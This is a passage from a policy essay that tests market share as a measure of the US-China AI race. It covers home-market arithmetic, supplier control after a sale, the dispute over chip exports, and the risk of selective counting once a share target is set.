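A simple calculation separates success at home from success abroad. Suppose China has a fraction *h* of the world's AI use, Chinese suppliers serve all of it, and they hold 5% of the market everywhere else. Then:

**Chinese suppliers' world share = *h* + 0.05 × (1 − *h*)**

If China has a quarter of world use, for example, the world share is 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75, or about 29%.

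| China's fraction of world use (*h*) | Chinese suppliers' world share | Most that American suppliers could have |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| 25% | 29% | 71% |
| 40% | 43% | 57% |

Chinese suppliers do equally poorly abroad in all three rows, yet their world share triples, entirely because of the size of their home market. A report that Chinese AI has "43% of the world" would be accurate in the last row, but an Indonesian minister could not learn from it what Indonesia's neighbours are buying.

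The last column affects Sacks's test. If Chinese suppliers keep all of their home market and 5% of the market elsewhere, American suppliers can reach 80% of world use only when China accounts for less than about 16% of it. China has between 19% and 32% of AI users, so American suppliers can't reach 80% of all users under these assumptions. The result is different for chips, because Chinese companies buy American ones, legally or illegally.

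Assuming that Chinese suppliers hold all of the Chinese market is a simplification, but a reasonable one for models and chatbots. JPMorganChase notes that China has blocked American models from operating in the country. Some people in China use American models through VPNs, which would lower the Chinese share a little.

Working backwards from a world share to a foreign one is riskier. The formula becomes:

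**Share outside China = (world share − *h*) ÷ (1 − *h*)**

With a world share of 29%, an *h* of 25% implies a 5% share abroad. An *h* of 20% implies 11%, and an *h* of 28% implies only about 1%. An error of a few percentage points in the size of the home market can therefore more than double China's apparent exports or nearly eliminate them. Any current estimate of *h* has a much larger error than that, so it is better to measure foreign use directly.

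In *China AI System #4*, Liao infers that people abroad use Chinese open models three times as much as people in China do. The inference compares an estimate that mainland China contributes only 5–6% of all tokens with a share of about 20% for Chinese open models. But 5–6% is about China's share among OpenRouter's customers, who are mostly outside China. The lowest estimate of China's domestic use is 50 trillion tokens a day, so foreign use would have to be at least 150 trillion a day for the ratio to hold. OpenRouter accounts for 19 trillion of that, and nobody has shown that other foreign use makes up the rest.

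### What a supplier can do after the sale

Politicians care about market share because they expect it to bring them something, such as income, dependent customers, influence over technical standards, or the power to cut off a rival. A high share alone doesn't guarantee any of these. Taiwan's TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security. That is well above Sacks's threshold, but few people would conclude that Taiwan is winning the AI race, because TSMC makes other companies' designs and depends on foreign equipment.

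Much depends on what the supplier can still do once a customer has the product.

| After the sale | Chips the customer owns | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the supplier keep earning? | Only from repairs and new orders | Yes, from each paid request | Only if the licence requires payment |
| Can it see the customer's data? | Not normally | Often, depending on the contract | No |
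| Can it stop the customer? | It can refuse new chips and support | Yes, within minutes | No, though it can withhold the next version |
| What does leaving involve? | New hardware and often new software | A new supplier and fresh tests | A new model and fresh tests |

Suppose Beijing ordered DeepSeek to stop serving Indonesia. If the firm with the contract app uses DeepSeek's own API, the app would stop working that day, though the firm could then switch to another company that hosts the same open weights. If the firm runs the model on a server in its own office, the app would keep working. China's share would include the firm's tokens in both cases if tokens are counted by model maker.

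Washington can't easily intervene either. American regulators have no direct control over a Chinese lab's release of an open-weight model, as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* points out.

Control may therefore lie in another layer. Fortune (2026) argues that the United States will stay dominant as long as it controls the infrastructure: data centres, clouds, servers and undersea cables, which American export controls and data laws can reach. The argument is persuasive when an Indonesian firm runs Qwen in an Amazon data centre. Model share would suggest a Chinese success, but Amazon can end the service and a US court can demand the data. The argument is less persuasive when a government has bought its own chips and runs downloaded weights on them. The United States can still refuse the next shipment, and the harm from that refusal grows each year.

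Customers are more dependent on a supplier when it is harder to leave. theCUBE's *Max Kan, SemiAnalysis*, a summary of an interview with an industry analyst, describes switching costs between models as low, so people choose mainly on quality. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), executives put more weight on price. The head of Kong, which sells gateways for AI traffic, reports a surge in open-weight use because leading models are "too expensive". Mozilla's technology chief thinks cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. To show dependence, an analyst therefore needs to know how many customers left after a price rise, how long the move took and what they gave up.

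Income also needs separate evidence. Liao asks whether profit goes to the model's developer or to whoever handles "billing and delivery". Only a small part of the spending on DeepSeek's models reaches DeepSeek, which suggests the second. According to CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, companies' commercial incentives will influence how AI develops and spreads. If so, a supplier that earns almost nothing from a large share of use may not be able to keep that share.

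Influence over standards is the hardest to demonstrate. JPMorganChase believes that models exported along with Chinese cloud services and telecoms equipment shape data rules, technical standards and regulators' expectations in the countries that receive them. This is plausible, but the evidence would have to come from those countries' laws, tenders and technical specifications, not from usage figures. JPMorganChase also argues that every deployment returns data and feedback that strengthen the supplier. That applies to hosted services but not to model weights that a company runs privately.

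Power to cut a country off is easier to recognise because governments sometimes use it. When China restricted exports of critical minerals in 2025, it had a large share of the market, a licensing system it could enforce and customers who couldn't quickly switch suppliers. JPMorganChase thinks the lack of alternatives has made Washington reluctant to retaliate. Chinese open-weight models also have a large share, but Beijing has no licensing system it can enforce on them, and users can quickly switch to other models.

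### The case for share as a target

The best argument for a target is that it directs attention to customers. A government that judges the race by benchmarks can count a model as a success even if hardly anyone abroad can afford it. Sacks argues that technology companies win by getting others to build on their products, and he criticised the previous administration's limits on chip exports for treating diffusion as "a dirty word". Early partners may train engineers, write software and sign contracts around one country's products, which would make later sales easier. Krishnan cites the agreement with the United Arab Emirates, under which regional partners are to build data centres aligned with the United States and buy American chips. The terms of that agreement are better evidence of influence than the number of chips.

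In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) see open models as a source of soft power for both the United States and China. They recommend more American support for open models, revised export controls and incentives for permissive licences to counter the influence China hopes to gain. However, nobody has yet measured how much influence a country gains by releasing a free model.

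Supporters also appeal to history. JPMorganChase points out that in earlier technological revolutions, wide adoption sometimes mattered more than invention in deciding which societies benefited. But that is an argument for using AI at home, which should be measured by the share of a country's own people and firms that use it. The United States ranks 21st on that measure, and selling models to other countries doesn't improve its rank.

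Sacks has not always judged the AI race by market share. After Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the top of a coding leaderboard in July 2026, he warned, "This is how you lose the AI race", and blamed American regulation. A leaderboard doesn't measure use, though it could be an early warning if quality decides adoption, as the SemiAnalysis interview suggests. The results of his two 2025 tests had not changed.

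### One layer against another

The most serious objection to a stack-wide target is that exports can raise a country's share of one layer while helping a rival in another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this objection at the same Axios event as Krishnan, arguing that selling American chips to China is self-defeating because even older chips help Chinese companies improve their models. Krishnan replied that the sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its progress. He had told another audience that China was getting neither America's best chips nor large quantities of them.

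That defence referred to the H20. By January 2026 the administration was moving to allow sales of the much stronger H200. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that Amodei compared this to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". According to Analytics India Magazine (2026), he also questioned the wider idea that selling American chips abroad increases American influence by embedding its technology. Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Amodei's company competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips and Nvidia gains from the sales.

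China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if the median estimate of smuggling is right. Another million from the United States would have increased China's stock by more than half, but would have raised American designers' share of the world's stock only from about 96.6% to 96.8%.

Krishnan's argument depends on whether each American chip replaces a Huawei chip, not on that 0.2 of a point. If Chinese buyers want more chips than Nvidia and Huawei together can supply, Huawei sells everything it makes and the imports are extra capacity. CNAS describes China as severely short of chips, which favours Amodei. But Axios notes that Beijing told its large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. That is evidence for Krishnan, because it would be an odd thing to do if imports did Huawei no harm.

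Both effects are probably real, but on different timescales. If the goal is a high American share of the whole stack, Amodei currently has the stronger case, because the American share of chips can hardly rise further, while the share of models is still contested and extra chips help Chinese developers there immediately.

Another objection is that chips are scarce. CNAS argues that every chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies, since even the H200 uses manufacturing capacity that newer chips need. When rules on H200 sales stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved some of its capacity at TSMC to its next generation of chips, which OpenAI, Google and others had already ordered. When supply is this short, a sale to China changes where the computing happens but doesn't raise the American designers' share, because another customer would have bought the chip. CNAS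 does favour exports to allies, partly because American AI companies need data centres there.

### A target invites selective counting

Once officials publish a target, they and their critics have a reason to choose the count that suits them, and they can do so without falsifying anything. For example, Wing puts the Chinese share of OpenRouter's traffic at about 56% when counting only identified vendors and about 61% when counting by the models' origin. Evli (2026), a fund manager, cites a Bloomberg figure of 48% for the end of June.

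The revenue gap also depends on which companies are counted. Evli compares DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu with OpenAI and Anthropic and finds Chinese revenue "on the order of one percent" of the American level. That is roughly right for each Chinese company alone. By Epoch AI's figures, the three together earn 3.6% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and adding ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax raises that to 10%.

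Token totals may be the easiest measure to cherry-pick. Tunguz, in *Beyond a Trillion*, puts Google at 32.7 trillion tokens a day, 574 times as many as Microsoft's Foundry service. Differences in customers can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so Google's figure probably includes tokens from its own products. Both companies are American, so an official could report a higher American share by including Google's figure or a lower one by using Foundry's.

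A target can also encourage unhelpful behaviour. If the target is a share of tokens, a government can raise it by paying companies to give tokens away through free models like the one MiniMax offered on OpenRouter. If the target is capacity, a government can promote sales to buyers who leave the chips in storage.

Fixing the definition in advance removes much of this freedom. Sacks's test could read: "In June 2030, American companies will have designed at least 80% of the AI computing capacity operating outside the United States and China, measured in H100-equivalents." The government would name the dataset now and keep the old series running if the method changed. It would also publish the American share of model use in the same countries alongside the chip share, so that readers could see if American models were losing ground while chips gained.
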